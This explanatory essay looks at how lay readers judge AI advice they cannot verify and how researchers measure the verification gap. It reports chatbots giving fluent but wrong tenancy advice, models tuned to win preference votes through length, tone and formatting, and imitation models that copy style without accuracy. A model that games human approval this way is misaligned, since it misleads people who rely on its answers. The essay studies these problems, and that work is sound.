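# How non-experts judge expert-level AI output, and what it costs to have experts check it

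## What a buyer of expert work can check

People without training in law, medicine or science often have to act on advice they could not have produced themselves. Until recently that advice came from other people, but a growing share now comes from chatbots built on large language models (LLMs), programs that write by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of text. Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, cites a 2025 poll in which half of British respondents would turn to AI over a traditional solicitor. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, cites consumer reports that between 62% and 74% of Gen Z and Millennials in the United States use generative AI to manage their finances. Chatbots answer in seconds and cost little or nothing to use, but checking their answers can cost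 far more, and the people who ask are often the least able to check them.

### A tenant's question

For a tenants' organisation in New South Wales, Ross (2026), in *AI & tenancy advice*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot when a tenant in the state has to leave if her landlord wants to move back in and has given her 41 days' notice by text message. Ross marked the replies against five points that a good answer should cover.

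All three replies were broadly right but contained mistakes. They correctly treated a text message as a doubtful way to serve notice. But ChatGPT and Copilot implied that the landlord must always allow 90 days, when 60 are enough if the tenant's current fed term is six months or less. Gemini gave the right periods but added that the owner's supporting evidence must be a statutory declaration, which none of its linked sources mentioned. ChatGPT also assumed that the tenant would now dispute the notice at the state tribunal. Ross says this is rarely the next step, because the tenant does not have to move until the tribunal orders it. The test covered only one question, and Ross concedes that using the free versions without signing in may have limited the systems' performance.

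The tenant can see that the reply reads well, deals with her landlord and her 41 days, and cites a statute or links to a source. If she follows the link, she will probably find a government page about renting. But she cannot tell whether the rule is still in force, whether it applies to a tenancy like hers, or whether the reply leaves out something that would change the outcome.

Rules sometimes lapse, and an answer based on the old rule reads just as well afterwards. For example, Demby reported in a headline on an American property-management site that the federal housing department had revoked its rule requiring 30 days' notice before eviction for unpaid rent. Whether the 60-day period applies depends on the length of the fixed term, which the tenant did not mention because she did not know it mattered.

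Omissions are the hardest to catch because nothing on the page shows that a point is missing. Bouzekrai, a law student at Sussex, describes a client who came to a housing clinic with nine legal grounds against her landlord, confidently argued and visibly shaped by AI. The underlying issues were real, but only one of the nine claims, for the deposit, was still feasible. It is a single case, but it shows why a lay reader would struggle to notice such an omission. The client would have had to know which claims she could still pursue, and the list gave her no way to find out.

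### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Phillip Nelson began this classification in 1970, and Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, the class that matters most here. A buyer can judge a search good by inspecting it before paying; *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as the example. A buyer can judge an experience good, such as wine, only after consuming it. The buyer of a credence good or service cannot judge its quality even after using it.

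Economists use that last term in two slightly different ways. Dulleck and colleagues apply it when the buyer can see the outcome but cannot tell whether he got what he needed. For example, a car owner can see that his car runs again but not whether it needed a new engine. Others apply it when quality is too expensive to judge even afterwards, as with food sold as organic. Expert advice fits both definitions, and *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical and legal advice among the classical examples.

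If the tenant packs and leaves, she never learns whether she had to. If she stays and the landlord drops the matter, she still can't tell whether the notice was invalid or he just changed his mind. Only a ruling would settle it, and by then she has already taken the risk of staying. Tangermann's *Woman Wins Court Case by Using ChatGPT as a Lawyer* relays the story of a Californian who lost a jury trial over her eviction and then overturned the notice with the help of ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity. She found out that her arguments were good enough because a court decided the case. Most people who take advice never get such a test, and the wins are more likely to make the news than the mistakes nobody notices.

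The degree to which a service is a credence good depends on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that medical care may not be a credence good at all for a patient with medical training. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative. Doctors' families may differ from other people in more than knowledge, so the figure does not isolate the effect of knowledge. A field experiment described by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, avoided part of this problem by sending one patient who needed no dental treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, 50 of whom recommended treatment.

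Much of this literature is about fraud, so comparisons with a chatbot need care. In the standard models, the seller knows what the buyer needs and may profit from concealing it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside the possibility that experts differ in their ability to make a diagnosis. The errors in Ross's test look like failures of that ability, and no one stood to gain from telling a tenant 90 days when the answer was 60. Either way, the buyer cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. But removing the motive to cheat, for instance by having one person diagnose and another sell the treatment, does nothing to prevent an adviser's honest mistakes.

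### How buyers of human expertise cope

People have long bought advice they could not judge, and have mostly managed by checking other things. They look for a licence, ask who has a good reputation, or get a second opinion. They also rely on the law to make the adviser compensate them if the work is bad.

Dulleck and colleagues tested several of these protections in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Buyers knew the prices but not whether they needed the expensive service or the cheap one; sellers found out, and then chose what to provide and what to charge. The researchers switched four conditions on and off in every combination:

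- liability, which obliged the seller to provide something good enough to solve the problem;
- verifiability, which let the buyer see what he had received, so that the seller could not bill for more;
- reputation, which let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before;
- competition between sellers.

In theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market work. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference, while verifiability had a minor effect at best. Reputation had little influence. Competition lowered prices, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little.

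An AI answer is largely verifiable but carries very little liability. The buyer can read every word of it, and a longer reply costs her no more than a short one, but she has no assurance that the answer is sufficient for her purpose. Erlei ran a game with LLMs as expert sellers and found that, without liability, human buyers were less willing to approach an AI seller than a human one. Every seller received a free and perfectly accurate diagnosis, so the result concerns trust and pricing rather than competence.

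It is unsettled whether the law will supply the missing liability. A law firm's alert from March, Barnes & Thornburg's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), calls liability for AI tools an open question. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois over a former disability claimant who had used ChatGPT to try to reopen a settled case. According to the complaint, as quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she filed 21 motions with its assistance. In May 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) quotes its argument that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool", and Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports its position that the complaint should be directed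 at people who misuse the product. But Nippon Life was the user's opponent, and damages paid to it would not help a tenant who lost her home because of bad advice. A New York bill described in *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* comes closer to protecting users, since it would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, OpenAI's own filing maintains that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, so the tenant has no professional register to consult. That is a real loss, but licensing also has drawbacks. In Law360's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom says the licensing rule exists to keep legal services good but also restricts access and can prop up lawyers' earnings. Many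 tenants who ask a chatbot have no licensed adviser within reach, and their alternative is a search engine or no help at all.

The evidence is divided on whether reputation helps buyers. The laboratory result suggests that it helps little, but Erlei cites a field experiment in which online ratings improved outcomes for consumers. Chatbots have reputations too, but a chatbot's reputation covers everything people ask it. A tenant who has had excellent help with recipes and cover letters has learned almost nothing about how well the same chatbot handles notice periods in New South Wales.

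Asking another chatbot for a second opinion takes only a minute, but agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it feels like. In Ross's three replies, ChatGPT and Copilot agreed on 90 days and only Gemini disagreed, so a tenant who went by majority vote would have concluded that 90 days was always the rule. All three drew mainly on the same government web pages. Two doctors who trained on the same textbook can also share a mistake, but systems that rely on the same sources may do so more often, though one question isn't enough to show how much more.

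### Fluency, plausibility and correctness

Fluency is how easily and naturally a text reads, whether or not it is true. Plausibility is how likely an answer seems to be true to a given reader. Unlike correctness, it depends on the reader and what they know.

Suppose that the tenant has a six-month fixed term and that her landlord, wanting to move back in, serves a notice of 70 days that is otherwise in order. She receives this reply:

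> In New South Wales, a landlord who wants to move back in must give you at least 90 days' notice. Your landlord gave you only 70, so the notice is invalid and you do not have to leave.

The reply is fluent, and the tenant finds it plausible because it names her state, the arithmetic works, and 90 days sounds like a number a statute would contain. But it is wrong, because 60 days' notice is enough in her case. A tenant advocate would find the same two sentences just as fluent but not at all plausible. A correct statement can also seem implausible. A tenant in the state need not move without a tribunal order, but someone holding a notice with a date on it could easily think that too good to be true.

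### Why polish once meant something

It is understandable that readers are impressed by good writing, because polish used to be evidence about the writer. Economists trace the explanation to Michael Spence's 1973 work on signalling, in which a signal is informative when it is easier for a capable person to send than for an incapable one. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how much employers valued such a signal on Freelancer.com, where they hire people for one-off coding jobs. Before LLMs, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, since they reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

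After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and among the workers they hired, a better proposal no longer predicted a finished job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones tended to have taken less effort. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where written proposals carried no information, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived, and that employers turned to work histories instead. Both papers use data from Freelancer.com, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

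The same reasoning applies to advice, although the percentages do not carry over. Someone who could explain clearly why a notice was defective, and cite the right section of the right act, had usually had to find and understand that section. Faking that took time and some skill. An LLM produces a clear explanation quickly and easily whether the law in it is right or wrong, so a tenant can now infer much less about the law from the quality of the prose. She is also less likely than the employers were to notice the change. Cui and colleagues saw the larger drop among experienced employers, who had hired before and could compare, whereas a tenant may ask about an eviction notice only once in her life.

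### The verification gap and overreliance

Ross could list what was wrong with the three replies because he started with five points that a good answer had to cover, but the tenant has no such list. The verification gap is the difference between how well a non-expert and a competent expert can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers can measure it by comparing how often each of them accepts right and wrong answers. The gap varies with the reader and the question, so a chatbot has no single verification gap. A narrow gap doesn't mean that the answers are safe to use, because when a question is too hard for the experts as well, the gap is close to zero but both groups still accept wrong answers.

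Overreliance is acting on an AI answer when it is wrong. The tenant overrelies if she stays put because of the 90-day reply. She does not if she calls an advocate because she cannot judge the reply, even though the gap in expertise between them is the same and somebody has to pay for the advocate's time. Overreliance can also continue after an expert corrects the answer. The Landlord Law Blog, which sees these disputes from the landlord's side, describes tenants who assume an answer must be right because it came from a computer, and who are annoyed when a lawyer or letting agent tells them otherwise. It suggests that some may conclude the lawyer is lying. That conclusion is not absurd from the tenants' position, because a lawyer's correction is also a credence good.

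## What non-experts look at when they judge an answer

A tenant who cannot judge the law in a chatbot's reply still judges the reply by its surface cues, the features a reader can assess without knowing the field. These include how easy the reply is to read, how long it is, how sure it sounds, how technical its vocabulary is and how it is laid out. Citations are also a surface cue, though a reader can at least look them up.

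Ideally, a researcher measuring how much a cue sways people would change only that cue. This is difficult with AI answers, because a model told to sound more confident also changes what it says. Researchers have instead measured the change in correctness separately, or used statistics to separate the cue's effect from that of the rest of the answer.

### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. It differs from the fluency of the text itself, since clearer print or a second reading raises it without changing the wording. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often.

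Repetition has a similar but better established effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino found in 1977 that people rated plausible statements as truer when they had encountered them in an earlier session, and many later experiments have produced similar results. A tenant who reads "90 days" in one chatbot's reply and again in another's may find the figure more convincing partly because of the repetition.

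Other findings about fluency have not replicated. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported in 2010 that people believed trivia less when a speaker with a foreign accent read it out, and attributed this to the extra effort of listening. Souza and Markman did not find the effect in 2013. In an influential 2007 study, Adam Alter and colleagues found evidence that a hard-to-read font makes people reason more carefully. When Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled that study with 16 replication attempts, the font made no difference to how many problems people solved. This gives little reason to expect that making AI answers harder to read would make readers more critical.

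These experiments used single sentences or short puzzles, so they give little idea of how large the effect would be for several paragraphs of legal advice.

### Assertive tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone by adding an instruction to requests for how-to guides, news summaries and product descriptions. One instruction told five language models to answer cautiously, as if they did not know the topic, and another told them to answer authoritatively, as if they knew it very well. A third asked for simple words, and a fourth for technical language. Crowd workers, recruited online and paid per task, marked factual errors in the answers without seeing the instructions. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers checked 300 of them themselves.

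| Hidden instruction | Answers where crowd workers marked a factual error | Answers where the authors found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The assertive answers contained factual errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet the crowd workers marked errors in them less than a third as often. They marked errors at 57% of the authors' rate in cautious answers and only 9% in assertive ones.

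The cautious answers had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and claimed less. The cautious instruction also made the models refuse far more requests, and these figures exclude those refusals. The authors concede that their checks were not strictly unbiased, but only a very large bias could explain a difference of this size.

The workers also worked quickly. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the study's median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. A tenant facing eviction would presumably read more slowly, but tenancy law is harder to check than a recipe for sloe gin.

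Workers also let a flaw in one respect affect their judgment of another. The researchers showed them some answers paired with the wrong request and told them to judge factual correctness regardless of the request. The workers still marked more factual errors in these answers, although the mismatch did not affect the accuracy of the facts.

### Technical vocabulary

Technical vocabulary had less effect on how many factual errors people noticed. The crowd workers marked errors at nearly the same rate in the simple and the technical answers, while the authors found somewhat fewer in the technical ones. If anything, the crowd workers ignored a sign of accuracy that might have helped them slightly. But they overlooked repetition in the technical answers, where the authors found it in 15.2% and the crowd workers in 3.2%. In the simple answers, the figures were 1.7% and 0.3%.

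Readers also tended to prefer answers that sounded assertive or complex. Hosking and colleagues report that overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They note that the direction of cause and effect is hard to determine, since good answers may seem more assertive because they are good.

Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2006 that readers thought an author less intelligent when a text used needlessly complicated words. The simple answers in Hosking's experiment imitated the way an adult talks to a child, so readers may dislike both overly simple and overly complicated language.

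### Length and formatting in the Arena votes

The best data on length and formatting come from Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By February 2026, Arena had collected more than five million votes.

The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. Each AI model gets a strength score, and the difference between two scores determines the odds that one beats the other. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the site, describes how the group gave style its own scores in the same calculation:

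$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each $z$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature (length, lists, headings or bold text), and each $\gamma$ is that feature's weight. The regression finds the strengths and weights that best predict the votes. The difference in length is divided by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) count for far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

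In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS rescaled the features to make the weights comparable. If it set one standard deviation to 1, as is usual, then between two equally strong models, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the votes. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins about 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists.

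An edge of six percentage points was enough to change the models' order because they were so close together. When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

These weights date from August 2024 and come from a regression that controls for which model wrote an answer but not for whether the answer is correct. The same model may write a longer answer when there is more to say. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning step by step, which may be both longer and better. Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of explanations directly and found that longer ones raised readers' confidence but not their accuracy.

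Later work suggests style still matters, though the evidence is thinner. In an undated blog post, ascl1u tried to predict the winners of 98,000 Arena votes from word counts, formatting and simple measures of tone, ignoring what the answers meant. The predictions scored 0.656 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

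Correcting for style does not measure whether an answer is true. On 14 July 2026 Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, weighted at 25% by default. To build it, Arena labelled more than two million claims from about 170,000 pairs of answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) defines a factual claim as one that credible sources on the internet support. At launch, visitors had to switch the new ranking on, so the default table still relied on voters to judge factual accuracy.

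### Copying the style of a better model

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) changed many cues at once in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained weaker, openly available models on a large collection of ChatGPT's answers, then asked about 70 crowd workers to compare these models' answers with ChatGPT's, without saying which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

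The training had not made the models more knowledgeable. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger of two LLaMA models scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. But their style had changed a great deal. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, and the imitation model 81%. When ChatGPT was asked the same question twice, it repeated the list format only 83% of the time.

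The researchers show two answers to a question about machine learning, one from ChatGPT and one from the imitation model. Both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitation model's is completely wrong, but a reader would need to know the subject to tell.

Some of the praise was deserved, because the imitation models stayed on task while the untrained models often failed to follow instructions. Crowd workers could see that improvement without any expertise. The researchers had left out programming questions because crowd workers could not review them reliably. The result therefore shows that people can overlook a large difference in factual knowledge when the style matches, but it does not show how often they would prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

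### Confidence and vocabulary without better judgment

In the experiments so far, people rated answers. Two studies from 2026 examined people's own judgments after they had taken advice.

In *It Matters How You Say It* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), 98 people judged whether 40 factual claims were true and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice and revise their answer. The researchers wrote the advice by hand in eight styles, some deliberately unhelpful. The advice raised overall accuracy from 56% to 72%. But confidence rose under all eight styles, including three that brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

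The clearest case was Socratic questioning, in which the adviser only asks a probing question. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the adviser asked, "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" After such questions, participants became more confident but no more accurate, and they spent 18 seconds longer on each claim than when the adviser stated the key evidence.

The non-experts' favourite style added plausible but tangential background. It raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Plain evidence ranked only in the middle of their preferences, but it brought a clearly significant gain in accuracy. Each style was used with a different set of five claims, so some of the differences between styles may come from the claims. The study may also have been too small to confirm that the 10-point gain was real.

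In the second study, *Diptych*, Zhong, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked 12 musicians to describe the differences between two recordings, first by ear and then with a system that measures the audio and uses a language model to explain the measurements. Four expert listeners rated the descriptions without knowing which stage each came from. The researchers could match 38 descriptions across the two stages. Counting a description as fully supported only if both experts who rated it fully supported it, 24 of the 38 passed when made by ear and 23 when made with the system.

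The later descriptions were often longer and more technical, mentioning stereo width, transients and compression where the musician had first given a plainer impression. This is the researchers' interpretation, as they did not count words or terms. Among the 35 descriptions with complete ratings, the musicians' confidence fell for three and rose for 15. Both experts fully supported only seven of those 15 after the musicians used the system. The study had no control group, so some of the added detail and confidence may have come from listening again. The system did help people notice more, and nine of the ten differences they added received at least partial support.

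Part of what the musicians picked up from the system was its way of writing. Because their notes come from musicians, readers may reasonably credit the technical vocabulary to a trained ear. A tenant who copies a chatbot's legal phrasing into a letter to her landlord gives the same false impression of expertise, and the phrasing may also make her own case more convincing to her.

### When a cue is good evidence

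It is still reasonable to use surface cues, because they are quick to read and a reader who knows nothing about the subject does better with a weak clue than with none. People can also learn how reliable a cue is. In 2007, Christian Unkelbach trained participants on statements where the ones that were easier to process tended to be false, and the participants came to judge easy statements as less true. But they learned this by being told which statements were true, and a person who takes advice on a credence good rarely gets that feedback.

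Users also appear to respond to more than style. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, estimates in a draft paper on the demand for language models that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's welfare gain, and 71% in coding. Programmers can run the code and see whether it works, which may explain part of the difference. The estimate concerns the overall quality of the models, so readers can't use it to judge whether a particular answer is right.

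How much a reader should rely on a cue depends on how much more often it appears in good answers than in bad ones. For example, Gudibande and colleagues found that 98% of ChatGPT's answers had an authoritative tone, against 57% of the weaker model's before its imitation training. If a reader thought an answer equally likely to come from either model, an authoritative tone would make the odds about 1.7 to 1 that it came from ChatGPT, the more accurate of the two. After the training, the figure was 98% for both models, so the reader could no longer use tone to tell them apart. Tone had become too easy to copy to be a useful cue, as had the job proposals that Galdin and Silbert studied.

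Companies that build AI models also have a direct reason to produce whatever voters like. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version of Llama 4 Maverick it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena changed its rules in response. Chen, Chiang and colleagues observe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that newer models on the site seem more emotionally expressive than older ones, and they introduce a further correction for this. Researchers have to identify a feature before they can correct for it, which gives developers time to find another.

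The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant gives its writing a recognisable style, even when the developer isn't trying to win a leaderboard. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models continue the same human-written passages before and after that training, at similar lengths. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 9.2% of the continuations from before the training and 98.5% of those from after it. No people judged the texts, so the study does not show that readers find the style persuasive. It does suggest that a tenant who asks several chatbots a legal question will see much the same style in each reply, whether or not the reply gets the law right.

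Bad style can still count against an answer. When Hosking and colleagues paired a suitable answer with one written for a different request, crowd workers rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. But even in 2023, fewer than 1% of the answers in that study had grammar or spelling mistakes, so a non-expert will rarely have such mistakes as a warning sign.

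## How to measure the verification gap

The tenant needs to know whether the answer she got is wrong, but crowd workers' ratings only show which answers people like. To measure how well people can tell whether an answer is wrong, researchers need answers they already know to be right or wrong, and readers who don't know which are which.

### The procedure

The researcher collects a model's answers to questions with settled solutions and marks each answer right or wrong. She then shows them to non-experts and experts, giving both groups the same time and tools. Each reader accepts or rejects every answer and says how likely it is to be correct, from 0% to 100%.

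The experts who take the test should not be the people who wrote the answer key, or they would score perfectly by definition. The wrong answers should resemble mistakes the model really makes. Planted errors are easier to control, but obvious ones overstate how well readers spot mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and had experts check the assessments. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

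### Accepting right and wrong answers

The accept-or-reject decisions give two rates:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{acceptance of correct answers} = \frac{\text{correct answers accepted}}{\text{all correct answers}}$$

The acceptance rate for correct answers and the false positive rate are much more informative together than alone. A reader who rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but gets no use out of the model, while a reader who accepts everything scores 100% on both rates. Subtracting the false positive rate from the acceptance rate for correct answers gives zero for both of these readers, and for anyone else whose decisions don't depend on whether the answers are right.

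One way to measure the verification gap is to subtract the percentage of wrong answers each group accepts from the percentage of correct answers it accepts, then compare the results for experts and non-experts. Suppose experts accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a difference of 60 points, while non-experts accept 80% and 65%, a difference of 15. The verification gap is then 45 points. The false positive rate, which is the percentage of wrong answers accepted, also matters for the dispute over whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing, since more readers accept a wrong answer when it is more convincing.

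### Calibration and discrimination

The readers' stated confidence adds information that a yes or no leaves out. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Researchers often measure it by expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the judgments into $M$ bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

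Here $|B_m|$ is the number of judgments in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of judgments, $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence in the bin, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose a reader gives half the answers a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. She gives the other half a 50% chance, and 50% of them are right. Her ECE is half of 0.30 plus half of zero, or 0.15. A perfect score is zero. An ECE of 0.15 can result from either too much confidence or too little, because the formula doesn't measure the direction of the error.

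Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC):

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}} \sum_{i}\sum_{j} I(C_i > C_j)$$

The formula pairs every right answer with every wrong one. For each pair, $C_i$ is the reader's confidence in the right answer and $C_j$ is her confidence in the wrong one. $I$ is 1 if she was surer of the right answer, 0 if she was surer of the wrong one, and, by convention, 0.5 if she was equally sure of both. The AUC is therefore the chance that she was surer of a randomly picked right answer than of a randomly picked wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

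A reader can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 55% of the time and she gives every answer a 55% chance of being right, her calibration is perfect but her AUC is 0.5. If she gives every right answer 99% and every wrong one 95%, her AUC is 1, but she is far too confident in the wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models and cites earlier studies that found only a weak correlation between calibration and discrimination for many confidence scores. The tenant would be well calibrated if she knew how often chatbots get notice periods wrong, but she would need discrimination to tell whether her own chatbot's answer was wrong.

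### Agreement, trust and spotting AI text

Recording how often people agree with an AI system is simpler, but the agreement rate doesn't separate good judgment from deference. Suppose that 55 of 100 answers are right. A reader who accepts all 55 right answers and 18 wrong ones agrees with the system 73% of the time, and so does a reader who accepts 28 right answers and all 45 wrong ones.

Agreement becomes informative once researchers measure it separately for right and wrong answers, as *EduPanel* did. Its experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. They had also rated the videos themselves, and they rarely revised those ratings after seeing the system's. Researchers therefore need to measure whether experts notice an error separately from whether they change their minds because of it.

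Stated trust has a similar weakness. If a tenant says she trusts a chatbot "a great deal", she is rating all its answers at once, so her rating can't show whether she trusts the right ones more than the wrong ones.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of whether people can tell AI-generated text, images and voices from human work, and found that accuracy was generally close to chance. Of 24 estimates for text, only two were statistically better than chance. These studies measured whether participants could identify the author, so they don't show whether people miss AI's mistakes, since both AI and people can write text that is correct or wrong. A tenant who asks ChatGPT a question also already knows that the reply came from an AI.

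### What readers could tell about three models' answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured calibration and discrimination in 301 people from the United States, most of whom had no expertise in the subjects of the questions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from high school to professional level. GPT-4o-mini, which the paper mostly calls GPT-4o, answered trivia questions in a word or two.

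The researchers first measured each model's confidence. For multiple choice, they took the probability the model gave to its chosen letter relative to the other three. For trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true". They then selected about 350 questions for each model, spread roughly evenly from low confidence to high.

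This selection gave people plenty of errors to find, but it also made the models look less accurate than usual. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of the selected questions. GPT-3.5 scored 55% on its selected questions, and PaLM 2 scored 50%.

In the first experiment, each of 122 participants saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence. The table compares their estimates with the model's confidence. The last column gives the researchers' estimate, based on a second experiment, of how readers would do if the explanation's wording matched the model's confidence.

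| Model and measure | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanation | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, ECE | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, ECE | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ECE | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. When comparing a right and a wrong answer from GPT-3.5, they were more confident in the right one about 59% of the time, while the model's own confidence was higher for the right one about 75% of the time. The discrimination gap is the difference between these two rates. It was 0.16 for GPT-3.5, 0.14 for PaLM 2 and 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini.

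The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mainly because readers overestimated how reliable the answers were. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o-mini, although that model had the largest discrimination gap. Readers of the trivia answers could judge reasonably well how often the model was right, but had little idea which answers were right.

Both gaps compare readers with the model's internal confidence, while the verification gap compares non-experts with experts, and the study did not recruit experts. Participants did estimate how well they would do on each multiple-choice topic. For GPT-3.5, those who rated themselves above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, a difference that was not statistically reliable. This is weak evidence about real experts, but it is a reason to test people's knowledge rather than rely on their own ratings of it.

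### Longer explanations and matched wording

The other 179 participants took part in the second experiment, in which the models wrote explanations in three lengths and with three levels of certainty: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version contained only the answer and the statement of certainty.

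Longer explanations raised participants' confidence but not their AUC, which averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. Participants did respond sensibly to the statements of certainty, and were least confident when the output expressed uncertainty.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model expressed doubt only when its internal confidence was low. They reused their existing ratings, keeping only those where the wording matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, as the last column of the table shows.

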